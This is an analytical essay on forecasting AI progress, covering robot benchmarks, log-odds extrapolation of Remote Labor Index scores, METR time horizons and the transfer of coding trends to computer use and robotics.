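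*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* proposes benchmarks in which people state a need, such as breakfast before they leave in 15 minutes, and the world keeps moving while the robot thinks. The team tested this idea in a simulated apartment. Astra correctly decided to turn off a burner once an egg had set, but the burner stayed on for about 90 seconds longer and the egg charred. It left a refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while carrying fruit to the table. It also kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap instead of turning it, until the sink overflowed. These are a handful of chosen episodes with no success rate, so they can't support a trend, but they show errors that a benchmark would miss if it paused the world while the robot was thinking.

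Besides success, forecasts about useful robots depend on at least speed, cost, reliability over many attempts, and transfer, but few benchmarks cover all four.

| Benchmark | Speed | Cost | Repeated attempts | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboArena | Only a time limit | Not in the ranking | Many comparisons, but one attempt per policy in each | Strong test, since volunteers choose new scenes and tasks |
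| RoboDojo, simulated | Limits steps, but not thinking time | Not in the score | 50 per task | Tested in the Generalization and Open groups |
| Ember-0 | Not in the headline score | Not in the headline score | 30 per task | No separate score |
| AA-Robotics-Sim | Reported separately from the score | Reported separately from the score | 10 per task | New scenes, but tasks the model has practised |
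| SenseTime team's real trials | Usually a one-hour limit | Depends on time and tokens | Very few | Eight robots, without demonstrations |

Showing that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 straight successes, so even 50 attempts per task are far too few. No row of the table would let a forecaster predict when a robot will do an unfamiliar task correctly, at a useful speed, and for less than a person costs.

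### Have general models overtaken robot models?

The case for general language models in robotics is stronger than it was in early autumn. They now hold the first two places in Playground's combined index of robot benchmarks, without the robot demonstrations that dedicated policies need. GPT-6.2 Astra doubled its predecessor's score on real arms within two months, and it now has competition from other general models. In October, the simulation platform RoboColiseum compared four multimodal models from families including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) describes the winner's margin as narrow. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could plausibly handle both the reasoning and the movements.

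The case against controlling robots with models like Astra is that they handle physical contact less well and respond slowly. Dedicated policies were far ahead in precision and long tasks when Zhang and colleagues made their comparison. *VICTR*, which studied Astra on a real two-armed robot, concluded that robot-specific policies still have the advantage in physical execution. Galbot needed 250 calls to Astra, at about 40 seconds each, to produce 30 seconds of simulated walking, which adds up to nearly three hours of waiting. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes and too large to run on the robot itself, which is a problem when the internet connection drops.

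General models have the advantage over dedicated policies when a task is new, requires understanding an instruction, and allows the robot to go slowly. When a company has hundreds of demonstrations of one operation and wants it done quickly and precisely thousands of times, the evidence still favours a dedicated policy. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) notes that the many Astra studies that appeared within weeks of the model's release each concentrate on particular benchmarks or settings, so each gives only a partial picture of what the model can do.

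The evidence for the dedicated models' advantage is also older. The 4% in precision tasks and the 11 failed plug insertions are results for GPT-6 Astra, and its successor has since completed knot and T-shirt tasks that no earlier model could. General models may well close much of the precision gap soon. The speed gap looks harder to close, because it is much larger and because making a model think less may reduce its ability to notice and correct mistakes.

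A system in which a language model decides what to do and a small, fast policy carries it out may well remain ahead of either kind of model alone. The SenseTime team's results on RoboDojo already suggest this. Anyone forecasting whether general or dedicated models will lead a robot benchmark therefore has to decide in advance how to count a system that contains both.

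## Extrapolating from a few scores

To extend a trend, a forecaster chooses a scale for the scores, fits a curve, estimates how far off the forecast could be, and tests the method on past dates. In February 2026, a forecaster using a straight line through the percentages would have predicted a best Remote Labor Index score of about 8% for that November. A straight line in log-odds would have given about 12%, but Anthropic reported 41.3%.

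### Choosing a scale

A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the number of projects AI completes, while a rise from 50% to 52% increases it by only 4%, yet the two look the same on a chart of percentages. A rise from 96% to 98% halves the number of failures but looks just as small. A rising straight line will also eventually pass 100%, which is impossible. The index's best score rose from 15.8% in July 2026 to 41.3% in November, or 6.4 points a month. At that pace it would pass 100% in August 2027.

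Log-odds avoid these problems. For a success rate *p*,

*L* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and going back, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*L*))

If *L*, the log-odds of success, rises by the same amount every month, the odds grow by the same factor every month. The success rate then follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. A score of zero has no finite log-odds, so statisticians often add half a success and half a failure to the counts. With that adjustment, 0 successes in 240 projects counts as about 0.2%.

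The choice of scale can change which of two gains looks larger. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, up from its predecessor's 65.6%. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, it scored 89.3%, up from 83.5%. The exam score rose by more percentage points, but the odds of success grew more on OSWorld, by a factor of 1.6 compared with 1.5 on the exam.

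### Choosing a curve

Forecasters interested in the best available system usually keep only the scores that set a new record. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) does this for 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. It fits a straight line and two S-shaped curves to each series, and chooses among them using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Each S-shaped curve has four parameters, so it can usually fit four scores exactly, and testing it takes at least five. With two or three scores, a forecaster can't estimate the ceiling or the shape of the curve and has to assume them. Fitting a straight line to the log-odds means assuming a floor of 0%, a ceiling of 100% and steady growth in between.

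Using this simple curve may lose little accuracy. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared an S-shaped curve with a much more flexible one on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found the two largely similar. But that test predicted scores from training compute rather than dates, and it covered far more models than any benchmark of long projects does.

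Keeping only the record scores tends to overstate ability, because the top system on a noisy leaderboard has usually been lucky as well as capable. When Scale Labs published the first Remote Labor Index results, the five systems had completed six, five, four, three and two projects. One different verdict could have produced a tie for first place.

### A forecast from February 2026

In February, the forecaster has two record scores, six of 240 projects (2.5%) in October 2025 and ten (4.2%) in February. November is nine months away. A straight line through the percentages rises by 0.42 points a month and reaches 7.9% in November. A straight line through the log-odds, which are −3.66 and −3.14, rises by 0.13 a month and reaches −1.95 in November, or 12.5%.

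These figures depend on details that a chart would not show. If the scores were only 14 weeks apart, from the end of October to early February, the two lines would reach 9% and 16%. Single verdicts matter even more. The log-odds line would give 23% if the judges had passed five projects in October and 11 in February, but 6.5% if they had passed seven and nine.

The forecaster can put a number on this noise. The standard error of a score's log-odds is √(1/*k* + 1/(*n* − *k*)), where *k* is the number of successes among *n* projects. That is 0.41 for October and 0.32 for February. The projection is

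*L*(November) = *L*(February) + (9/4) × [*L*(February) − *L*(October)]

which multiplies February's error by 3.25 and October's by 2.25. Treated as independent, the errors combine to √((3.25 × 0.32)² + (2.25 × 0.41)²), or 1.4. The 95% interval for November therefore runs from 0.9% to 69%.

Although this interval is wide, it is much better than a confident forecast of 12.5%. It contains the actual result and gives a score of 41.3% or higher a probability of about one in eight. Its lower end is below the score that AI had already reached. The best score so far can't fall, so a sensible forecaster would have raised the lower end to 4%.

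### The same forecast from July

Claude Fable 5's first published score, released in July, was 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, so the score corresponds to 35 successes. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety later gave the score as 15.8%, which matches 38 of 240.

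| Forecast for November 2026 | Straight line in percentages | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| From February, through October and February | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| From July, through February and July | 25.6% | 38.6% |
| From July, best fit to all three scores | 21.0% | 29.9% |
| Reported score | 41.3% | 41.3% |

The log-odds forecasts from July average about a third, much closer to the result than the February forecasts. For the line through February and July, the 95% interval for noise runs from 22% to 59%. It is narrower than February's because a score based on 35 successes is much more precise than one based on ten, and because the forecast is only four months ahead. Using 14.6% instead of 16.1% would have lowered that line's forecast from 39% to 34%.

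### Noise, scaffolds and acceleration

February's log-odds line projected odds of 0.14 for November, but the reported score corresponds to odds of 0.70, about five times as high. The miss is only 1.1 standard errors, so sampling noise alone could explain it. The early pace was measured so imprecisely that the index's scores can't prove that progress sped up after February.

The scaffold probably explains part of the miss too. In the leaderboard's original set-up, Scale Labs capped spending at $30 per project. The July tests allowed more, especially for Fable 5, and added an AI critic. Nobody published a score for the same model in both set-ups, but two related models give a rough upper limit on the effect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.2% in February, and its successor Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in July. If Opus 4.8 was at least as good a model, the new set-up multiplied the odds of success by at most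 2.1. Multiplying February's projected odds by 2.1 raises the forecast from 12.5% to 23%, still far below the actual 41.3%. This limit is uncertain because the two Opus scores are based on ten and 20 successful projects, and because Fable 5 may have gained more from its critic and larger budget than Opus did.

This correction also changes when progress seems to have sped up. Without it, the odds doubled about every five months until February and about every two and a half months from February to July. If the scaffold contributed the full factor of 2.1, the models themselves were still improving at the old pace in July and sped up only after that. Between July and November, the odds doubled about every two months.

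Fairly good evidence suggests that the models really did improve quickly in that last period. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 scored 17.9% and 41.3% in the same results table, a 3.2-fold rise in the odds, or between about 2.1-fold and 4.9-fold allowing for noise. METR (2026) also evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos and Fable as the same underlying model with different safeguards. METR's judgment is based mainly on a task about training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic, so it supports a general improvement but is weak evidence about freelance work.

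Comparing odds across benchmarks helps separate general improvement from improvement specific to the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic's table gives percentage scores for both Fable models on 11 benchmarks, and the median rise in the odds is 2.1-fold. The Remote Labor Index has the third-largest rise, after tests of robot control and chart reading, which fits the earlier guess that Fable 5.2 improved most in visual work. A forecaster in July could perhaps have anticipated the general improvement from other benchmarks, but would have had trouble foreseeing the additional rise on this one.

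### A larger test on past scores

One benchmark and one outcome can't show whether extrapolation works in general. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks of mostly short questions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted the scores of each later group by fitting each method to all the groups before it. They counted errors only for models that were the best of their time.

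The simplest method fitted an S-shaped curve from release date directly to benchmark score, and its typical (root-mean-square) error was 12.5 percentage points. Two-step methods did better. They fitted a straight line from release date to a measure of general ability, then an S-shaped curve from ability to benchmark score. The error was 8.2 points when the measure of ability came from the models' scores on other benchmarks, and 9.5 when it came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. A two-step method that used training compute instead of release date, with Arena ratings as the measure of ability, had an error of 19.7 points, so adding a step doesn't always reduce the error.

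These results are respectable, but the conditions were easier than those a forecaster of remote work faces. The benchmarks were cheap to run, many models had scores in the middle of the range, and each prediction covered only the next group of models. The error figures are also imprecise because few models set records.

The scaffold mattered more than the choice between the better forecasting methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues, in the simple scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues built, and 62.2% in the best public one. They forecast scores for January 2026 of 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best. A forecaster who doesn't specify which scaffold a question refers to adds 33 points of uncertainty, more than three times the method's typical error.

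Tests on past data can also make a method look better than it is if later knowledge leaks into them. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, had Claude estimate how accurately AI systems would answer a benchmark's questions, without showing it any results. On seven benchmarks that predated the end of Claude's training data, its estimates explained 50–89% of the differences between systems. On eight newer benchmarks, without sample questions, its estimates ranked systems little better than release dates did. Human forecasters have a similar problem. Anyone who now prefers log-odds for the Remote Labor Index already knows that the score rose sharply, so the example above is weaker evidence for log-odds than a forecast recorded in February would have been.

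### The Robot Intelligence Index

Robot benchmarks are so short-lived that few have a long record of their own. Playground therefore combines several benchmarks into a single rating, the Robot Intelligence Index. As with Elo ratings, a lead of 400 points means tenfold odds, in this case of outscoring the other policy on the same benchmark:

odds that A outscores B = 10^((*R*_A − *R*_B)/400)

The oldest reference point is π0, the top policy in October 2024, with a rating of about 1,250. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 2,051 in November 2026. Its lead of about 800 points means odds of about 100 to 1 in its favor.

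A combined rating can still track progress after individual benchmarks saturate. It can also compare two policies that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other policies link their benchmarks. These comparisons are weaker when there are few links. For example, Playground had rated GPT-6.2 Sol on only one robot benchmark, so the model's position relative to policies on the other benchmarks depends entirely on systems tested on that benchmark and at least one other.

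Playground draws two trends through the leaders' ratings. Over two years, the odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months. Since September 2026, they have doubled about every five weeks. It applies both trends to the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots, of which the best language model currently finishes one in ten. In a year, the slower trend would raise this to about a quarter and the faster one to about nine in ten.

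The odds of outscoring π0 grow about fivefold in a year if they double every five months, and about 1,350-fold if they double every five weeks. The projections also need an assumption about how these odds relate to the odds of finishing a task. If the odds of finishing the hardest tasks grew just as fast, the two trends would lead to a 37% and a 99% chance of finishing them. Playground's lower figures imply that the log odds of finishing grow only about 0.6 times as fast as the log odds of outscoring π0. That ratio may not hold for a different set of tasks.

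The projected time and cost per finished task follow from the success rates. The best language model now needs about 30 minutes and $115 for each task it finishes, because nine attempts fail for every one that succeeds. At a success rate of 90%, it would need about three minutes and $12. This assumes that the speed and price of a single attempt stay the same, though the price will probably fall.

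There is much less evidence for the three-month trend than the smooth curve suggests. Four successive leaders stayed near odds of 20 to 1 from September until early November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra then added 281 points within eight days, roughly three quarters of the three-month rise. A forecaster who had fitted the same curve on November 8 would have found little growth since September.

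The jump is hard to dismiss, though, because two companies produced it separately. On precision tasks, where the index showed no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, the leader's odds rose 21-fold in three months. Playground believes that AI companies have begun to train their language models specifically for robots. If so, the recent gains could be the easy first ones or the first results of a large and lasting investment, and the ratings fit both explanations.

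Playground also published the slower projection, despite its commercial interest in evaluating developers' models, but its summary of the article gives only the faster one. An interval from 25% to 90% describes the evidence better than a 63% forecast made by averaging the two projections, because the average doesn't show their disagreement, which the next few releases will largely settle. The slower projection is the better starting point for dedicated robot policies, whose ratings have stayed on the two-year trend.

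### Do the curves mean anything?

A more fundamental objection is that most benchmark scores have no natural unit. A gain of ten percentage points can represent a little progress or a lot, depending on which tasks the benchmark's makers happened to include.

Suppose AI masters one new level of difficulty every month. One benchmark has 20 tasks at each of five levels, so its monthly scores are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Another has 80 tasks at the third level and five at each of the others, so its scores are 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% and 100%. Someone who saw only the second set of scores would report a breakthrough in the third month and a slowdown after it, even though progress was steady. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't solve this, because the conversion stretches the ends of the scale by a fixed formula that ignores how the tasks are spread across levels.

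The Remote Labor Index could easily have such a cluster. If many of its projects had been failing for the same reason, such as poor control of 3D software, a single improvement would have moved them all from failure to success. The AI's gain on those projects would be real, but the jump would be a poor guide to the speed of progress elsewhere or to the next jump.

Some questions don't need a unit of progress. "Will the best automation rate exceed 60% by June?" is about the share of these projects that judges would accept, and it has an answer whatever that share means for AI in general. But an extrapolation used to answer it still assumes that the curve will keep its shape.

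Forecasters can also choose measures with more natural units, such as hours of human work, dollars earned or cost per finished task. These are easier to interpret, but the results sometimes don't follow the expected pattern. The Center for AI Safety could not derive time horizons from its index because success on the projects did not fall as they got longer.

The most ambitious reply is to build a common scale from many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this with a statistical framework, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a similar approach for its Capabilities Index, borrowed from educational testing, where students who sat different exams still need comparable marks. In its usual form, the expected score of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark with difficulty *D* is

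score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into a percentage, and α is how steeply the score rises with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all known scores together. Epoch AI notes that a steep curve means the benchmark will probably saturate quickly, while a shallow one can distinguish between models over a wider range.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on its scale, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It suggests using this trend to forecast scores on individual benchmarks that have few results so far. For a new test of accounting projects, for example, a forecaster would estimate *D* and α from the scores of a few models with known capability, then use the general trend to predict future scores. The forecast would then rely on a much longer trend than one drawn through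 two scores, but *D* and α are uncertain when the first scores are all near zero.

A common scale evens out quirks in how individual benchmarks were built, but it can't remove biases that they share. Benchmark makers tend to choose tasks that current models narrowly fail, and developers train for the popular tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists deliberate optimisation and leaked test questions among the main weaknesses of trend extrapolation. Many benchmarks also resemble each other, so agreement among 20 of them is weaker evidence than agreement among 20 independent measurements.

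The best evidence that the curves are informative is how well past extrapolations have done. The same review notes that extrapolation worked reasonably well for computer chips, and Pimpale and colleagues found errors of about 8 to 10 points for their better methods. Benchmark scores that followed no regular pattern would have been much harder to predict. The objection applies most to reading a slowdown or a breakthrough into a single benchmark's curve, and least to a short-term forecast of the same score with a realistic uncertainty interval.

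### How wide the interval should be

A line fits two scores perfectly, so there is no way to tell from them how far scores usually stray from it. The forecaster has to calculate the sampling noise, as in the February example, and add an allowance for changes in the test. A reasonable allowance is a standard error of 0.7 in log-odds, which corresponds to doubling or halving the odds. For February's forecast, the combined standard error is then 1.6 and the 80% interval runs from about 4% (the score already reached) to about 50%, so the two scores can't answer a question that needs a narrower range.

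With more scores, their scatter around the line gives a first estimate of the error. The usual formula for the interval's half-width, in log-odds, is

*t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²)

Here *s* is the scatter, *n* the number of scores, *x* the date of the forecast, *xᵢ* the dates of the scores and *x̄* their average. For an 80% interval, *t* is 1.64 with five scores and 1.40 with ten. The four records of the Remote Labor Index have a scatter of about 0.3 around their best line. With that value and evenly spaced scores, the 80% intervals around a central forecast of 50% are:

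| Number of scores | Forecasting half the record's length ahead | Forecasting the record's full length ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 31% to 69% | 25% to 75% |
| Ten | 35% to 65% | 32% to 68% |

These are minimum widths, because the formula assumes that the trend stays straight and the test stays the same. If the scaffold, the budget or the judges may change, the forecaster should also halve the odds at the lower end and double them at the upper end. That widens the first interval for five scores to 18–82%. Even with ten scores and an unchanged test, an 80% interval in the middle of the range should rarely be narrower than 12 points on either side, because a typical error of 9.5 points implies that width.

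Scores count as separate data points only if each adds new information about the trend. Ten models tested in the same month show performance at only one date, and two releases eight days apart, as in Playground's index, are closer to one data point than two. When a trend fitted to all the scores and a trend fitted to only the latest ones give different forecasts, the forecast interval should cover both until later scores show which fits better.

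## Borrowing a trend from better-measured tasks

A forecaster who has too few scores to extend can borrow a trend from a better-measured field, usually coding. The forecaster estimates how far AI performance in the target field is behind and assumes it will follow the same path later. The gap can be a lag in months or a discount, such as assuming that AI can handle accounting projects only a tenth as long as the coding projects it can handle. The forecast depends on whether AI progress in the two fields keeps moving together.

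Forecasters usually borrow the trend in time horizons, which measure difficulty in hours of human work, because almost every field has tasks that take a person two hours.

### How METR computes a time horizon

For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to try them and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can grade. The AI attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

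log-odds of success = β · log₂(*h*/*t*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are zero, so the AI succeeds half the time. β averaged about 0.6 on METR's original tasks, so doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 45%. An AI with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 35% of four-hour tasks and 80% of 24-minute tasks.

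METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates. From 2019 to 2025, the record horizon doubled every 196 days, and METR (2026) got the same figure after revising its tasks in January 2026. Recent growth was much faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, estimated it at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the AI is typically several times faster on tasks it completes. It doesn't mean that the AI can do half of all two-hour tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

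METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. This matters for forecasts of remote work because a long job can be a short task done many times. Entering a year's invoices may take a bookkeeper 200 hours, but an AI with a modest time horizon might manage all of it.

### Levels and growth rates in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same curve to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores instead of new tests. It also estimated a trend for Tesla's driving software by a separate method.

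| Field | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use through a screen or web page | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to software |
| Tesla's self-driving | Not directly comparable | Doubled about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None estimated |

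Apart from driving, the fields differed far more in their levels than in their growth rates. This gives some support for borrowing coding's growth rate, though not its level. But the evidence for similar growth is thin where forecasters most need it. Computer use was the only field with a short horizon, so METR couldn't tell whether such fields tend to catch up or stall. METR also notes that people may build benchmarks mainly in fields that are about to progress. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid US occupations, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test. Driving was the only physical skill in the comparison, and it improved most slowly.

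For many benchmarks, METR had only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both *h* and β. METR therefore assumed that β was 0.6, as in software, and warned that this assumption can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the typical task length.

The method also requires AI to do worse on tasks that take people longer. On video benchmarks, models scored only slightly lower on longer videos. On SWE-Lancer, the price of a freelance coding job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall with project length either. A forecaster can still borrow a growth rate for the index's overall score, but can't convert that score into a task length in hours.

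### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster in March 2025 wants to know when AI will complete week-long (40-hour) projects that consist of operating ordinary office software. METR's comparison supplies rough starting values, and the forecast needs these assumptions:

- AI has a 50% horizon of 100 minutes in coding.
- The horizon for computer use is 50 times shorter, or two minutes.
- Both double every four months, the faster of the two rates METR had reported.
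- Benchmark tasks are as hard as real work of the same length.
- A 50% success rate is enough.

A 50-fold gap is log₂ 50, or 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use is about 23 months behind coding, which matches METR's estimate of roughly two years. Coding needs log₂(2,400/100), or 4.6, more doublings to go from 100 minutes to 40 hours (2,400 minutes). That takes 18 months, so coding reaches 40 hours in September 2026. Adding the 23-month lag, computer use reaches 40 hours in August 2028.

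| Changed assumption | Forecast for week-long computer use |
|---|---|
| None | August 2028 |
| The gap is 100-fold | December 2028 |
| The AI must succeed 80% of the time | May 2029 |
| Real work is as hard as benchmark tasks ten times as long | September 2029 |
| Computer use doubles every six months | April 2030 |
| Both fields double every seven months | Early 2031 |

The growth rate matters most, because the forecast covers ten doublings and slower growth lengthens each one. A twofold error in the gap moves the date by only four months.

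The coding half of the forecast turned out well. METR's November 2026 update found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information). The computer-use half is harder to check. The forecast put the horizon at about an hour by November 2026, which implies a 95% success rate on two-minute tasks. Anthropic reported 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the computer-use benchmark that METR had used. That score is roughly consistent with the forecast, but a test of short tasks can't show whether AI is on course for week-long projects.

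A fixed lag only makes sense if both fields grow at the same rate. Driving performance doubled about 0.6 times a year while coding performance doubled three times, so the gap between them grew more than fivefold each year. If robot manipulation behaves like driving, a forecast that assumes a constant lag behind coding will be far too optimistic.

### Chess and the choice of field

Epoch AI objects that the time horizon depends largely on the field chosen. Its example is chess, where Tamay Besiroglu calculated horizons of decades for today's computers. He put those of the early 1990s at hours or days, though no computer of the 1990s could do a day's work in an office.

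Epoch AI acknowledges that the calculation depends on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to hours, and nobody knows how well people would play if they could think about a game for ten years. The example still works because any plausible conversion would give absurd results. Some researchers once considered chess highly relevant to general intelligence, just as many now treat coding as the best guide to AI's wider abilities.

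Coding is probably a better guide than chess was. A chess program could only play chess, while the models that set coding records also write reports and control robot arms. But coding is easy to check, so it probably improves faster than work that only a client can judge. Epoch AI puts more weight on METR's doubling time than on the time horizon.

Reliability is another problem. Epoch AI calculated that raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% would shorten a one-hour horizon to under a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. AI can also lack the context a job requires. An AI that writes good emails still can't answer many real ones, because it doesn't know the user's schedule or what the user discussed with a colleague last week.

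METR's researchers are also cautious about the numbers. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. It also warned that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. The interval was wide partly because METR had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that included the record horizons of 2025.

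*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports borrowing the growth rate rather than the level. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more, rising by 28–47% when failed human attempts were counted. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's better professionals tended to get the harder tasks, which can't be checked with the public data.

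A second reanalysis suggests that the growth rate can also be misleading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. On METR's tasks, difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If office tasks follow the same pattern, the computer-use horizon in the example could have jumped from two minutes to 30 much earlier than forecast. A forecaster who took that jump as the new growth rate would have expected week-long projects too soon.

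### Where the measure stands in late 2026

Even within coding, forecasts based on time horizons have missed. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a record horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours, or a work week. Her forecast already allowed for growth somewhat faster than the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

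The estimate for Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that the model failed. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic.

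*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update, which added much longer tasks to the measure. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown had not happened. The times people would take on the added tasks are estimates, so the newest horizons depend more on METR's judgment than the early ones did.

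The update also included work that a program can't easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two tests are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest forecasters should assume much shorter time horizons for work that requires judgment than for coding.

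Some data on real work can now help estimate that discount. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how AI agents perform in the company's own research. The agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Their success rate ranged from 79% on checking training runs to 25% on complex programming for running models. If both kinds of task took people equally long, that gap would correspond to a 16-fold difference in time horizon at METR's usual β. "AI research" may therefore be too broad a category for a single borrowed trend, even inside one company.

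*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticises benchmark horizons using the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and compared them with the companies' internal results for the same models. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available in September, Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the internal figure must have been about 12 minutes.

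These ratios depend partly on the 80% threshold. OpenAI's 46% result puts its internal 50% horizon at perhaps two hours, about a twentieth of a work week. Impossible tasks could also explain some of the gap, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of the internal tasks were impossible as set, the AI would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. At METR's usual β, that alone would make the 80% horizon five times shorter.

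A large gap probably remains after these corrections. If real work is 20 times harder and AI improves at it just as fast, the delay is 4.3 doublings, or about 16 months at the current pace. Naam argues that AI improves more slowly at real work. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much less than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but if it is typical, forecasters need a discount that grows over time.

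### From coding skill to robot skill

Robotics is a harder test of borrowing a trend because it requires vision and movement as well as reasoning. General language models often control robots by writing code, so their skill with robots should depend on their coding skill. Playground compared 21 language models' ratings on its Robot Intelligence Index with their average percentile on 13 coding benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both measures.

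A forecaster might reasonably have used this relation to predict the robot skill of the next models from their coding scores. Playground fitted a line to the 13 models released before October 2026, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points above that line. The line predicted a rating of about 1,670, or 11 to 1 odds of outscoring π0, the index's reference point, but the actual odds were about 100 to 1.

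The prediction was lower than the rating of about 1,730 that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, already had. A more careful forecaster would have started from that rating and added points for the improvement in coding, where the average percentile rose from 79 to 86. Between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, a 20-point rise in coding went with a 70-point rise in the robot rating. At that rate, the forecaster would have predicted a gain of about 25 points for the new Astra, but it gained 317.

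Playground checked whether the result depended on the choice of coding benchmark, and Astra was roughly 400 to 550 points above the line on every benchmark that listed it. Controlling for general intelligence scores as well only reduced the 382-point gap to 362. Based on coding scores alone, Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above the line, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro were close to it. The relation therefore still held for some new models but failed for the two leaders, which matter most when forecasting the best available system.

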